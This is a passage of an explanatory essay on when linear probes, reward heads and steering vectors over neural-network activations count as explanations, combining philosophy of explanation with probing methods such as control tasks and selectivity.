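# When a linear readout over learned features counts as an explanation

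## What is a linear readout, and what lies beneath it?

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of arithmetic steps, and at each stage it holds a list of intermediate numbers. The readout multiplies each number in one of these lists by a fixed weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a single score. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and the latitude of places among the properties that researchers have found in language models with linear methods. The sum is easy to inspect, but the numbers that go into it are harder to interpret because nobody chose what they should stand for.

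### Layers, activations and features

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe how a transformer processes text in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"). An embedding step replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a linear step produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

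An activation vector, written h, is the list of numbers that the network holds at one layer for one input position. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so the vector after layer L is the original embedding plus the updates from layers 1 to L. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

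A learned feature is a property of the input that training led the network to encode. Sometimes a single unit (one number on the list) encodes a feature, such as a unit that is large when the text mentions the colour blue and near zero otherwise. Often no single unit does. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which has led researchers to look at directions instead. A direction is a vector of length one in activation space, so a feature that lies along one is spread over many units. Another reason to prefer directions in the residual stream is that no single coordinate there has special status. An engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave identically.

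### The readout by hand

A linear readout computes a score, w·h + b, from an activation vector h, where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. For example, if h = (3, 1), w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the score is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. If the readout is a yes/no classifier, a positive score means yes. If b were −6, the score would be −1 and the answer would be no.

If h = (4, 3), the score is again 8 − 3 = 5. The two activation vectors differ by (1, 2), which is perpendicular to w, and changes perpendicular to w don't affect the score. There is only one such independent direction when h has two numbers, but there are 4,095 when it has 4,096.

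Three tools in common use rest on this arithmetic, and they stand in quite different relations to the model.

A linear probe is a readout that a researcher fits after training. The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled examples through it, records the activation vectors, and searches for the w and b that best predict the labels. The probe is not part of the model, so removing it does not change how the model behaves.

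A reward head is a linear readout that is part of the model. Developers who train a language model on human preferences commonly build a second network, a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to score answers. Its final linear layer, the head, computes the score from the last activation vector. Training adjusts the head along with the layers beneath it, and the model can't produce a score without it. Language models also end in linear readouts, one for each token in the vocabulary. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so it computes about 32,000 readouts each time it predicts a token.

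A steering vector changes the activations instead of reading them. To push the text from negative towards positive sentiment, for instance, a researcher adds a vector v to h while the model runs, and the later layers compute from h + v. In the example above, adding (2, 0) gives (5, 1) and raises the score from 5 to 9. Adding (1, 2) instead moves h slightly farther but leaves the score at 5. Later layers may still respond to that change.

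### The linear representation hypothesis

All three tools draw support from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this is a family of claims. At least three of them need to be distinguished.

The claim that a model represents concepts linearly can mean three things. The first is that concepts can be read linearly, so that for some w and b, w·h + b tracks the concept, where h is the model's activation vector. The second is that they are composed linearly, so that h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The third is that they can be changed linearly, so that adding the right vector to h shifts one concept and leaves the others alone. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the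 Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) illustrates reading and changing with the same concept. A probe can measure how probable it is that a model's output will be in French, and adding an English-to-French vector can switch the output into French.

The vector that composes a feature and the vector that reads it can differ, even when both claims hold perfectly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show why in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, using a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. To put numbers on their example, suppose a network encodes cat along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 then has the activation vector 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1). Reading cat with its own direction gives 3, which is too high because the happy feature adds 1 to the reading. The weights (1, −1) give the correct value,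 2, because they are perpendicular to the happy direction.

Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what happens when the coordinates change. Doubling the first coordinate of every activation vector turns (3, 1) into (6, 1). The readout (2, −1) must then become (1, −1) to keep its score of 5. A steering vector with the same entries, (2, −1), must instead become (4, −1) to produce the same shift. A computer stores both as lists of numbers, but Yao and colleagues treat them as different mathematical objects, which one can equate only after choosing a way to measure lengths and angles.

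Park and colleagues proposed an inner product under which the vector that reads a concept and the vector that changes it coincide. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theorem covers only the final layer, just before the model scores its vocabulary, while in experiments on language models, the clearest readouts and the most effective interventions keep turning up in the middle layers. Nobody has a settled explanation for this mismatch.

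The scope of the hypothesis is also unsettled. The strong version holds that every feature a network uses is a direction, but there are good counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported but very hard to refute. Whether a feature appears linear also depends heavily on how a researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies the model,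 layer, feature and dataset. That seems right, and it means that most general statements about "linear features" are weaker than they sound.

### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. It may store the extra features through superposition, which means letting their directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress artificial features and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were active most of the time, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity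 in its neighbours. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since units that respond to several concepts can arise without it.

Interference limits linear readouts more than nonlinear ones. Suppose a layer has m features, at most k of which are active at once. For a nonlinear decoder, a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough. Garg and colleagues proved that for a linear decoder, the requirement grows almost with the square of k. It grows only logarithmically with m, so a layer can still hold very many linearly readable features. But doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions a linear decoder needs, while it only roughly doubles what a nonlinear decoder needs.

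Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for separating overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder converts h into a much longer list z that is almost entirely zeros, and its decoder rebuilds h as a sum of a few "dictionary" directions weighted by the entries of z. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the size of z. Each entry of z is a linear readout of h, cut off at zero and learned without labels. People, or other models, work out afterwards what a direction stands for by examining the inputs that activate it. Some worry that the dictionary reflects the autoencoder more than the network, since two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn different features. *A Testable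 Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) partly eases this worry. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions on two models that convert text into vectors, and about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary.

### Why the features are opaque

Nothing so far explains how the network computes h. Elhage and colleagues state in the toy-models paper that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activation vector is linear. A transformer with 50 layers and a residual stream 5,000 numbers wide typically has 20,000 feed-forward units per layer, four times the width of the stream, or a million in total. Each unit applies a nonlinear function at every token position. A prompt of a hundred tokens therefore involves roughly a hundred million nonlinear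 steps, not counting attention, before the readout adds one step that anyone can check.

In the residual stream, h is a running sum of updates, but this doesn't guarantee that one can trace a feature back through the addition. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that each update is a nonlinear function of the stream before it. Adding a vector at layer 10 therefore also changes every later update, in ways that can't be predicted from the sum. Linear tools may still work well in the middle of a network, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments, not from the architecture.

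Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They wanted to see how the representation changed from layer to layer and to catch faults in training, such as a stretch of layers that carried no useful signal. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the error of a probe that predicted the image's category fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

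That fall had a puzzle behind it, which Alain and Bengio took as their starting point. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, since everything in them comes from the layers before. What improves is the form of the information. They compared a photograph of a lion with the same picture printed as raw computer code: the code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph helps someone who needs to run. A probe measures how far the network has brought a property into a form that a weighted sum can pick up, and it is silent on how the network did so. It can even register progress where no learning has happened. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. (Researchers later devised a correction, selectivity,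 for accuracy that a probe achieves by memorising.)

A weighted sum can reach an error of 2% using the features of an untrained network. In a trained network, the sum follows millions of steps that nobody can describe, so it is unclear what this simple last step explains.

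## What separates an explanation from a successful prediction?

For much of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account treated explanation as very close to prediction. Carl Hempel, its best-known defender, held that we explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and a description of the circumstances, so that anyone who knew both would have expected the event. The philosopher James Woodward reviews counterexamples to this account in *Explanation*. We can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

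A statistical correlation can help predict an event without explaining it. A storm is more likely when a barometer falls, but the falling barometer doesn't cause the storm, since low atmospheric pressure causes both. Several causal arrangements of pressure, barometer and storm would produce the same probabilities, so correlations alone can't show which is right. A linear probe with 99% accuracy likewise establishes only a correlation between activations and labels, so it needs further evidence to count as an explanation.

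### Dependence

Woodward proposes that an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. A longer pole would have cast a longer shadow, so the shadow depends on the pole. Moving the light also changes the shadow but leaves the pole as it was, so the pole doesn't depend on the shadow.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, turn this idea into a test for formulas. An explanation gives the values of some variables X₁ to Xₙ, a formula Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and the value of Y that follows. The formula explains Y only if it would still hold after some interventions that change Y. An intervention here is a change to the X variables that affects Y only through them.

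Hitchcock and Woodward's main example is linear. Suppose the height of a plant is Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser, and U covers unknown sources of error. If adding water ΔX₁ and fertiliser ΔX₂ would change the height by about a₁ΔX₁ + a₂ΔX₂, they count the formula as an explanation, though a shallow one. The formula fails if someone adds a great deal of water on the last day of the growing season. A theory of plant physiology would be deeper because it would still hold in such cases.

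A linear readout has the same form as the plant equation, and whether it passes the test depends on what Y is. In a reward model, Y is the score. Changing h by Δh changes the score by exactly w·Δh, because that is how the model computes it. For a probe that detects French, Y is the language of the text, and changing h during a run doesn't change that language. The activations depend on the text, so inferring the language from them is like inferring the pole's height from its shadow.

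Researchers fit a probe to learn about the model, not to find out why a text is French. They therefore need to explain something the model does, such as replying in French. The probe's equation doesn't include the reply, so someone has to intervene on the activations to find out whether the reply depends on what the probe reads.

The reward head passes the test for every possible h, but it is still shallow. Hitchcock and Woodward compare Galileo's law of free fall, which relates the time an object takes to fall to the height it falls from, with Newton's laws, which also account for the mass and radius of the planet. Galileo's law treats those as fixed background. They suggest that making such hidden dependence explicit is perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation. A reward head relates the score to h and treats everything that produced h, including the words of the answer,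 as background.

Philosophers who define understanding as an ability require much the same thing. According to *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), understanding something means knowing what depends on what, and a person shows this knowledge by making correct inferences. According to *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), a person who understands something can manipulate a mental representation of it. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski combine the counterfactual account of explanation with an account of models as tools for inference.

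By this standard, someone who knows that w = (2, −1) understands a little. They can infer that raising the first activation by 1 raises the score by 2, but they would have to run the network to find out how deleting a sentence from the prompt would change the score.

### Mechanisms and their gaps

In another tradition, explaining something means describing how it works. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, one neuron signals to another by releasing molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the voltage of the second cell. If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what one of those activities is.

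A readout is the last step in a chain that runs from input to activation vector to score. Multiplication and addition fully explain how the activation vector produces the score. The step from input to activation vector spans all the layers below the readout, and for most features it remains unexplained.

A computer can list every arithmetic step behind this arrow, but Woodward's discussion of gases suggests why such a list wouldn't be enough for an explanation. Suppose someone could trace all 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of gas as it expands into a larger container. The record would still omit that a vast number of other paths would have led to the same final pressure. A good explanation identifies the range of conditions under which the pressure would have been the same, and when it would have been different. Physicists do this with variables that summarise many molecules at once, such as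 temperature. By the same reasoning, a readout isn't defective merely because it leaves out the hundred million nonlinear steps beneath it.

Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a firing neuron, which is a simple component in one explanation and a whole mechanism of opening and closing ion channels in another. They argue that no level is uniquely correct and that researchers should choose among levels by purpose. A learned feature can therefore serve as a component of an explanation before anyone has worked out how it is computed, provided that it has a regular effect on the rest of the network.

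Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They accept an explanation of a trained network only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A linear probe meets some of these criteria better than others.

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the whole software system, which may also include a method for choosing each word, outside tools or several models working together. A probe meets this requirement because it reads the network's own activations.

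An ontic explanation refers to real entities, while an "epistemic" one may rely on convenient fictions that help people predict. It is an open question whether a probe gives an ontic explanation. The activations are real, but any list of weights defines a direction, so a fitted w may not correspond to anything the network uses as a unit.

A causal-mechanistic explanation traces a chain of causes with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with explanations that cite a purpose (the heart is for pumping blood), a general law, or a statistical relation in which knowing X changes the probability of Y. A probe by itself provides only a statistical relation, so it is not a causal-mechanistic explanation. A reward head isn't one either, because it provides one causal link but not the links before it.

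The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to be falsifiable, meaning that it yields testable predictions. A probe easily meets this requirement because anyone can check it on new examples.

These standards differ on whether an explanation needs a chain without gaps. Hitchcock and Woodward call the plant equation an explanation even though it leaves a large gap between water and height. Machamer and colleagues discuss only molecular biology and neurobiology, and they say that not every explanation has to describe a mechanism. Requiring a chain without gaps seems right for someone who wants to know how a network works from end to end, but too strict as a test of whether a readout explains anything at all.

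### What is to be explained

Williams and colleagues note that the search for a mechanism typically begins by identifying and describing the phenomenon to be explained. People who discuss readouts often skip this step, even though the same weights can fully explain one phenomenon without explaining another at all.

Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether a film review is favourable. The readout fully explains why the label is predictable by showing that favourable and hostile reviews fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary perpendicular to w. But it doesn't explain how the network came to separate the reviews, because the readout starts from h, which the network has already computed.

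Explaining a single output is a different task. Suppose a reward head has weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0, and two answers have activation vectors (3, 1) and (4, 6). Their scores are 5 and 2. Relative to the second answer, the first loses 2 points on the first activation and gains 5 on the second, so it wins by 3. This explains the ranking in terms of activations, but not why the second answer's second activation was 6.

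Explaining a general behaviour takes more than an exact account of two scores. Suppose the reward model tends to favour long answers. The head helps explain this tendency only if someone also knows which activations rise with length and has checked that they do so across many kinds of answer.

### Five claims about a readout

Five claims need separate names, because it is easy to mistake evidence for one of them for evidence for another.

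A concept is available if a linear readout can recover it from the activations. It organises the representation if it shapes the directions along which activation vectors vary most. A concept can be available without organising the representation. Suppose the activation vector h has two numbers. The first is −100 or 100 depending on the topic of the text, and the second is −1 or 1 depending on whether the subject of the sentence is plural, with all combinations equally common. A readout with weights (0, 1) recovers whether the subject is plural perfectly, but the second number has one ten-thousandth of the variance of the first.

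Something like this may happen in image networks. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", describes a network that learned only to sort objects into categories. A linear decoder could read an object's pose from the network's intermediate layers, although pose is a nuisance variable for that task. The decoder's success doesn't show how much of the variation in those layers comes from pose, which has to be measured separately.

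Identity means that the readout represents the concept it is named after, rather than something that accompanies that concept. Organisation can hold without identity. Suppose that in a collection of reviews, every favourable one comes from a newspaper and every hostile one from a web forum. The largest direction of variation may separate formal from informal prose, and a readout along that direction would predict sentiment perfectly. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, the condition in the world that it stands for. In this example the vehicle is real and prominent, but a researcher who labels it "sentiment" has misnamed its content.

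Use means that later computation depends on what the readout reads. Baker and colleagues give an example of how identity could hold without use. A person watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the field drifts overall. Parts of the person's nervous system may carry correct information about the direction of individual dots, while only some of those parts contribute to the judgement.

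Origin means that we know how the network computed the feature. With a reward head, we usually have use without origin, because the score depends on h by construction but we don't know how the layers below compute h.

These claims don't each presuppose the one before, so use can be well established while identity remains open. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's strike at prey. But researchers still dispute what exactly the activity there represents and in what format, as Baker and colleagues report.

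Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a definition of representation that combines several of these claims. It sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry enough information about the property to train a successful probe. Second, removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Third, it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. If activations from an input that has the property are copied into a run on an input that lacks it, the model should predictably treat the second input as if it had the property. The third condition is the most demanding because it tests identity and use together. For example, copying in a direction that carried formality would make the model treat informal prose as formal, even if a researcher had labeled the direction as something else.

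Baker and colleagues are more permissive. They distinguish whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. Alain and Bengio's photograph of a lion showed that a state can carry information without having it in a usable format. Linear decoding is a standard test for a usable format, on the assumption that the next stage of processing can compute a weighted sum. Linear decoding supports what philosophers call a "how possibly" explanation, which describes how the system could work. A "how actually" explanation also needs causal evidence. Such evidence exists for the brain area that responds to faces, where electrical stimulation makes people see face-like images and damage impairs face recognition.

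### Testing the claims on a robot

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these claims on one feature of one network, π0.5. This model takes camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction, and produces movements. The feature was task progress, defined as the fraction of time remaining, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the robot finishes.

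A feature is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new examples like those it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, stays correct when researchers change the parts of the input that the feature depends on. It is steerable if pushing the activations h along the probe's weight vector w makes the model act as it would on a suitably changed input. To raise the probe's reading by δ, one adds δw/‖w‖² to h, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With w = (2, −1), that sum is 5, so adding (2, −1) to h raises the reading by 5.

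The robot's progress was easy to decode in the weak sense that a probe at layer 0, the earliest language-model layer the researchers examined, explained 95% of the variance in the progress labels. The researchers then kept the images the same but changed the object named in the instruction, so that "put the pear onto the plate" became "put the apple onto the plate". The robot in the images was making no progress on the new instruction, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had probably learned to read progress from the images alone.

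Bhardwaj and colleagues responded by training a new probe at layer 10 on examples that included swapped instructions, each labeled 1 (no progress). This probe's output stayed near 1 after a swap, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. They count the result as strong decodability, which is generous because their own definition requires success on changed inputs without retraining, and this probe had already trained on swapped instructions.

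In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy from fruitfulness. Accuracy is fit to the data available when someone proposed the explanation, and fruitfulness is success on later data, including data of a new kind. The layer-0 probe is the most accurate by a wide margin, but as an account of progress on the instructed task, it fails on the first new kind of data. That failure should count for more than the 0.95.

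For the steering test, Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the layer-0 activations towards 20% more progress. Probes at the later layers detected no change, and the robot's movements didn't become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that the model represents progress without acting on it. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because they steered along the layer-0 direction, which had failed the language test, and didn't try the layer-10 direction, which had passed. They acknowledge that they tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

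Another of their experiments comes closer to separating whether the activations encode the fruit's identity from whether the robot uses that information. When they changed the fruit named in the instruction, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. A probe could distinguish the instructions using the layer-10 activations, but the difference in activations had no visible effect on which fruit the robot chose.

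The vocabularies line up only roughly, and none of them has a term for every claim.

| Claim | Robot study | Use and usability | Conditions for a representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Weak decodability | Usable format | Information, though not necessarily linear |
| Organisation | None | None | None |
| Identity | Strong decodability, for the inputs changed | No separate aspect | Misrepresentation, in part |
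| Use | Steerability | Actual use | Use |
| Origin | None | None | None |

### When a summary is enough

It can be reasonable to ask less of a readout. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right explanation depends on its intended use. Guarantees about a safety-critical system require high precision, while a rougher account may be enough for monitoring or steering. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2003) argue more broadly that which scientific theories count as intelligible depends on context and changes over time.

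In the robot study, for example, the layer-0 probe failed the language test and the steering test but worked well as an alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the probe's reading with the progress they expected by that point in the run, and flagged the run when the robot fell too far behind. When they disturbed the robot's camera images with blur, noise, colour shifts and obstructions, the alarm ranked a disturbed run above a normal one about 96% of the time. The better of two rival detectors, which had trained on labelled examples of disturbances, reached 89% on kinds it had not seen. An operator who only needs to know when to stop the robot can reasonably ignore whether the model uses what the probe reads.

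Brain-computer interfaces seem to support the same attitude. Engineers look for neural activity from which they can decode an intended movement, and in principle it doesn't matter whether the brain uses that activity for anything. But Baker and colleagues cite work on macaques in which the patterns that could control a device effectively were mostly ones already well established in the brain, which suggests that the brain's use of a pattern does matter.

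A summary can be very accurate and contain nothing about causes. Woodward's example is factor analysis, a linear statistical method. If each of n intelligence tests has a known "loading" on one common factor, we can derive all n(n − 1)/2 correlations between pairs of tests, so ten loadings yield 45 correlations. Woodward doubts that we learn anything from this compression about why people score as they do. The same doubt applies to a probe, which compresses thousands of labelled activation vectors into one list of weights.

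An explanation's purpose can determine how precise it must be and how much of the underlying mechanism it must cover, but any explanation must show that the outcome depends on the factors it cites. Although the plant equation is rough and holds over a narrow range, a gardener can use it to decide how much to water. The robot's operator can use the alarm to decide when to intervene, but needs other evidence to find out what to fix.

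## Does probe accuracy reflect the representation or the probe?

Availability is the most modest of the five claims, but a probe's accuracy may be a less direct measure of it than it seems. A probe is itself a trained model, so high accuracy may reflect both the activations and what the probe learned from the labels. Researchers disagree about how to separate these two contributions, and some doubt that separating them makes sense.

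### How much a linear probe can fit

Three points on a plane, not all on one line, can be labelled yes or no in eight ways, and in every case a straight line can separate the yes points from the no points. With four points, no straight line can do this for two of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, these are the two in which opposite corners match and neighbours differ.

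The same holds in more dimensions. In d dimensions, a linear readout can reproduce every labelling of up to d + 1 points, as long as the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments such as three points on a line. For N points in general position, the number of labellings it can reproduce is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as on paper.

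If activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, a probe can fit any labels on 4,097 examples, even labels from coin tosses. With 8,194 examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. It may fit fewer on real activations, since fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes. Perfect fits are still common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier, tested on six datasets at 28 layers each, made no errors on the training examples in 152 of the 168 cases.

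Accuracy on the training examples therefore provides almost no evidence, so researchers test probes on held-out examples. A probe that perfectly fitted labels assigned by coin toss would still score about 50% on new examples.

Held-out data protects against memorising only to the extent that its examples are new. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed activations from the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They kept all the activations for a question on the same side of the split, because activations from one chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. A subtler problem with text is that new sentences mostly reuse words from the training set. A probe that has stored a label for "market" during training can use it whenever "market" appears in the test set. Held-out data also does not help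 if some other property accompanies the concept throughout the dataset, because the held-out part has the same flaw.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how accurate a probe could be by memorizing labels for words. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word of a sentence at each of two layers. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe uses a word's vector to pick one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

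For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, sampling from the real distribution of tags so that common tags stayed common. Every occurrence of a word received the same tag, so if "run" was assigned "adjective", it was an adjective in both "a long run" and "they run". They trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these tags and tested it on new sentences.

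The control tag for "run" is unrelated to the word's grammar or meaning, and to the tag for "walk". The probe can succeed only if the vector identifies the word and the probe's weights store a separate tag for each word. On words that weren't in the training data, its accuracy is no better than chance. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Task and probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
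| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The first two probes differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while the probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has about a million, and the extra capacity added little except the ability to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, barely changed selectivity, which was 4.1 with it.

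In the dependency task, the probe has to find the word that a given word attaches to in the grammar of the sentence ("dogs" attaches to "chase" in "dogs chase cats"). The control rule for each word type was to attach always to itself, always to the first word or always to the last. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words with a formula that is linear in each of their two vectors. It was the more selective of the two, but the probe with a hidden layer was 3.3 points more accurate on real sentences, and Hewitt and Liang accept that one might prefer it here, because some information about syntax may not be available to a bilinear formula. (Their discussion credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

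Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have reached a good score by memorising. There is little evidence on whether probes actually do this. Hewitt and Liang compared errors and found that the larger probe often tagged names like the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. They suspected that it was combining two cues, the final "s" and the signs of a proper name, into a distinction that ELMo itself doesn't make.

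### When the less accurate layer is more selective

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, and several earlier studies had found the same order. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second.

Subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives control accuracies of 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. Real accuracy fell by 0.6 points between the layers and control accuracy fell by 6, so selectivity rose only because word identity became harder to read. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer use word identity as a clue to the part of speech, and that this explains their small advantage in accuracy. That is plausible, but the numbers establish only that a probe on the second layer did nearly as well with less help from memorised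 words, not that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

The comparison is most useful against an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights, and a linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy, barely below its accuracy on the second trained layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, so words were much easier to identify from the untrained version. Accuracy alone would miss this difference and make ELMo's training seem to have added almost nothing to that layer.

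### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as ones that only the probe can learn. If so, probe accuracy on them should not depend on which network produced the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* with GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights. On random tags, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 48.75% on the trained model to 35.76% on the copy, and that of a probe with hidden layers fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. The tags and probes were of the same kind for both networks, so the difference must come from the activations.

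They also tried prompting, which needs no separate probe. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to put before the text so that GPT-2 would output the right tag as its next token. On the trained model, prompting had a selectivity of only 19.8, the lowest of the three methods. But on the random copy, it scored 13.14% on real tags, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe scored 38.84%. Prompting therefore seems to memorise the most when judged by the control task, but the least when judged by the random network.

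Hewitt and Liang have a partial reply, since their comparison of ELMo's layers already assumes that some vectors make memorising easier than others. They liken a probe to a craftsperson, whose work depends on materials as well as skill. The objection rules out treating control accuracy as a measure of the probe's capacity alone, but two probes on the same layer can still be compared because they read the same vectors. Across layers or models, a difference in selectivity can reflect changes in both task accuracy and control accuracy, so a reader needs both figures.

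Negative selectivity does not show that a model lacks information about a concept. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two language models, with a control task for each concept. For two of the concepts, the length of a grammatical link and a word's depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity was negative at every point, meaning that the probes did better on the control task. The researchers explain that these properties depend mostly on context, whereas word identity is easy to read, so random labels for words are easier to predict. Selectivity for both concepts still rose steadily over training.

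The opposite distortion occurred with statistics of word sequences, such as the probability of a token given the previous one. The test set contained no sequence from the training set, so the probe could not reuse memorised labels and did worse on the control than a constant guess would. This made its control score negative, and subtracting that score made selectivity higher than the score on the real labels.

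### The case for the best possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. They propose that probing should estimate mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about the tag T that disappear when one knows the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

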